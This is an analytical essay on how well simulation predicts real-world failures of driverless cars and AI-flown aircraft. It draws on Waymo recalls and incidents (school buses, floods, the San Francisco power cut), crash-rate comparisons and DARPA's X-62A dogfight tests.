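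Repeated runs also matter because some driving simulators give different outcomes for the same test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls this problem flakiness and treats it as separate from the simulation gap. A manufacturer that reports one successful run of each scenario may have been lucky. One that compares a single simulated run with a single real one can't tell whether a mismatch comes from an inaccurate simulator or from variation between its runs.

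## What deployed cars and aircraft have shown

Accidents and traffic violations show which failures a company's tests missed, but rarely whether a simulator was to blame. The dangerous situation may never have come up in testing, or a simulator may have modelled it wrongly, so that the software passed. The driving software may also have worked as designed while something around it failed, such as the staff who help the cars remotely. An outsider can't tell these explanations apart without knowing what the company simulated and what happened in those tests, which companies seldom publish.

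The best-documented recent cases involve Waymo, whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When a company finds a safety defect in its cars, US law requires it to file a recall report, even if it can repair every car with a software update. These reports are public and give dates and causes that companies wouldn't normally disclose.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended the stop sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes the event in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation in October. In Austin, Texas, the school district (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo on 20 November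 to report 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one of them, according to the district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo noticed an increase in violations and found the cause in October. It installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The company linked 12 citations, but no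 collisions, to the defect.

The faulty release may not explain every violation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, a count that starts three months before the release.

The defect came from the combination of two features that had caused no known trouble on their own. A simulator could have exposed it, but only if the simulated bus and traffic led the car to make the same wrong prediction. Waymo may not have run such tests, or it may have run them with simulated traffic that never triggered the fault. The recall report gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

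### Testing the correction

In the report, Waymo describes its testing of the correction only as "successful validation" and doesn't specify whether it took place in simulation, on a track or on the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, claimed the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

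In its letter, the Austin district counted five violations after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of the cars involved may not have received the correction yet. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said there were two or three more violations afterwards.

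Waymo also told The Independent (*Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*) that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". That suggests it was studying whether the cars recognised the buses' signals, which is a different problem from the one in the recall report. A car park with real buses is a good place to study lights, but a poorer one for finding errors in judging what other drivers intend, unless somebody also recreates the traffic.

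On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

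The correction may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the repair, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year afterward. In Austin, the district put the rate at 1.5 violations a week in November, when it had counted 19 violations. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets in March. If the two counts cover the same kind of event, the rate between them was about 0.4 a week. The correction or Waymo's later changes probably prevented many violations, but clearly not all. The absence of citations since March is also encouraging, although that period includes the summer holidays.

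No one outside Waymo can check the comparison with human drivers either. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Waymo accounts for a tiny share of these, but also for a tiny share of the traffic, so the comparison requires the number of times each group met a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for that number and for every test and simulation related to the incidents, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA asked a similar question about simulations in a separate investigation into a car that struck a child, but the public copy of Waymo's reply shows no readable answer to it. The public therefore doesn't know whether simulation missed these failures, though NHTSA may.

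Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, while "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is slightly unfair, because only one driver learns from a ticket, while a software correction changes thousands of cars, though a shared defect also affects them all at once.

### A wrong answer from a person

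One of the later Austin violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. It then prompted a remote assistant, a Waymo worker who helps cars in unclear situations, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped. This account comes from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

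The car stopped correctly, detected its own uncertainty, requested guidance and received a wrong answer. The absence of a driver is not enough reason to blame a simulator for this event. The software was still partly at fault, since a more confident system wouldn't have needed guidance, and a more cautious one might have stayed stopped while the stop arms were out.

A simulation can easily hide a failure like this. If the simulated assistant always answers correctly and at once, every uncertain stop ends well. Suppose instead that a car asks for help at 5% of stopped school buses and the assistants are wrong 1% of the time. The car would then pass one bus in 2,000 illegally, even if its own decisions were perfect. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so even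 that low rate would produce a few violations each week. These rates are invented, but developers can measure the real ones and put them into a simulator.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The water swept it into a creek, according to SFist. The car had detected water that might be too deep to cross but only slowed down. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May because, on faster roads, its software could slow for a flooded lane without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) dates the affected software back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before that drive exposed it.

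The cameras and other sensors apparently worked, so better simulated images would not have prevented this failure. The car made the wrong decision about what to do next. SFist suggests that Waymo had overcompensated for earlier cars that stopped in traffic for small puddles. Whether or not that is what happened, there is a real trade-off between stopping for every wet patch, which blocks the road, and never stopping, which means the car will eventually drive into deep water.

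Waymo's tests may have left out floods, or simulated them in a way that made slowing down look safe. A simulator can show realistic water on a road while calculating the car's motion as if the road were dry. The simulated car would then slow down, drive through and pass the test, and more visual detail wouldn't reveal the mistake. The car would fail only if it floated or lost its grip, and a developer would have to add those effects deliberately. Waymo hasn't disclosed how it tested for floods, so this is only one possible explanation.

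On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. Waymo issued a later recall because its software had allowed cars to enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. It again restricted driving, this time on freeways, while it worked on the software. Restrictions like these reduce the number of situations in which a simulator's errors matter, but they don't make the simulator more accurate.

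### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service about an hour later.

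Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops in ordinary traffic jams and behind other vehicles. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car.

A simple queue explains why the trouble began so suddenly. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute, and each of $c$ assistants can answer $\mu$ a minute, the staff keep up as long as $\lambda$ is below $c\mu$. Above that, the number of waiting cars after $t$ minutes is roughly

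$$Q(t) = (\lambda - c\mu)\,t$$

Suppose, for example, that 20 assistants each answer two requests a minute, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only seconds, but at 50 the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. I invented these numbers because Waymo's filing doesn't include its staffing or request rates. The number of requests also can't keep growing forever, because a waiting car doesn't reach the next intersection, where it might need help again.

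Waymo's software could evidently handle a dark traffic signal, so a test of one car at one such signal would have found nothing wrong. The failure appeared only when hundreds of cars needed help from the same few support staff. To find it in advance, Waymo would have had to simulate the whole fleet with its support staff, or simply estimate how many requests a large power cut could produce. The failure was mainly operational, and Waymo's changes fit that reading. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell all its cars that an area has lost power.

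Waymo called the circumstances a "novel challenge". Self-driving cars had been stranded together before, though perhaps not on this scale. Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised NHTSA on safety, wrote in 2023 about a driver trapped among 20 cars belonging to Cruise, a rival company, after the cars lost contact with their remote centre. Her IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, also describes a clear modelling error. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said the software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the laser readings that showed its true position. The wrong model was in the car rather than in a test simulator, but a simulator with only ordinary buses would have made it look correct.

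### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Individual failures say little about how safe the cars are overall. For that, researchers compare crashes per mile. If a fleet has $k$ crashes in $m$ miles and human drivers have $b$ crashes per mile, then

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{k}{b\,m}$$

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own researchers, is the most detailed published comparison. It covers the company's driverless trips up to January 2025 and matches the human benchmark to the same places, road types and vehicle types. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles than the benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent than in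 the benchmark.

More recent company figures are similar. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. NPR gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and intervals matter most for severe outcomes because those are rare. If human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes over the same distance and the cars had two, the reduction would be 85%, but with so few crashes the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 98%.

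The evidence on deaths is even more limited. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution told The Texas Tribune that the cars' fatality rate "is already much lower" than that of human drivers. Waymo has now driven roughly 200 million miles. Human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used for their mileage estimates. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about an 11% chance of covering the same distance without a death.

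Waymo's employees chose the benchmarks and the company supplied the mileage, but the crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires and publishes. NPR notes that analyses by *Ars Technica* and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that the cars are safer. NPR also discloses that it receives financial support from Google, a sister company of Waymo.

Cummings is more critical, writing that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. She linked this to phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. Her 2023 figure covers several companies, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's later results. It also matters which outcome is measured, because a car that brakes unpredictably could cause many small collisions but few serious ones.

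How crashes are recorded can matter as much. Austin's city government counted two crashes involving self-driving cars in 2024, while The Texas Tribune found somewhat fewer than two dozen in NHTSA's data for the same city and year. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, so a benchmark for minor crashes depends on an estimate of how many are missing. Comparisons of serious injuries are more trustworthy because those injuries are harder to overlook.

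Even a correct crash rate would not have revealed the school-bus defect, because it caused no collisions. Waymo responded to questions about the buses by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries, which did not address the defect. Crash rates also leave out incidents in which cars block ambulances or intersections. They are evidence that simulation has not badly misled Waymo about ordinary city driving, since errors of that kind would probably have shown up after so many miles. But they don't show how much simulation contributed to the good result compared with road tests, remote staff or restrictions on where the cars drive.

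### A simulated human driver

Waymo has also used a model to judge a real accident. On 23 January 2026 one of its cars struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

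This comparison concerns reaction and braking, and it starts with both drivers at the same speed. A careful person might have approached more slowly, since it was the time of day when parents drop off their children. If a car brakes at a constant rate $a$ over a distance $d$, its speed on impact is given by

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

where $v_0$ is the speed at which it approached. From Waymo's figures, $2ad$ is at least $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$ in units of mph squared. With the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. The real calculation is messier, because the child was moving too. Still, one mile per hour may have separated a minor injury from none. NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school, which a model that takes the approach speed as given can't settle.

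### AI agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. The US defence research agency DARPA used it to test agents trained in simulation for close-range dogfights. The project followed a 2020 contest in which an agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. That agent received perfect information about its opponent's position. It also relied on head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid pilots to use because of the risk of collision.

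AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA reported the following February that the team had met no major problems but had seen some differences from the simulated results. By September 2023 the aircraft was flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. It didn't specify how many of the changes corrected errors that came from simulation, and some were presumably planned improvements. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that the team fed flight data back into the simulator for further training, much as the developers of the Swift racing drone had done.

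Several safeguards limited the damage that a simulation error could do. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft can also disengage experimental software automatically when it exceeds set limits. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and only then flew the two aircraft nose to nose.

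The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet to each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were just over a second from meeting. A safety pilot could hardly have corrected a late mistake in that time, so minimum separations and the gradual build-up probably protected the crews more than the switch did.

The flights show that agents trained in simulation can control a real fighter under close supervision. DARPA hasn't published matching scores from simulation and flight, or even who won the dogfights, so the flights don't measure the performance gap. The supervision also differs from Waymo's. A safety pilot watches throughout and can take over without being asked, while the assistant in Michigan saw the school bus only because the car had sent a question.
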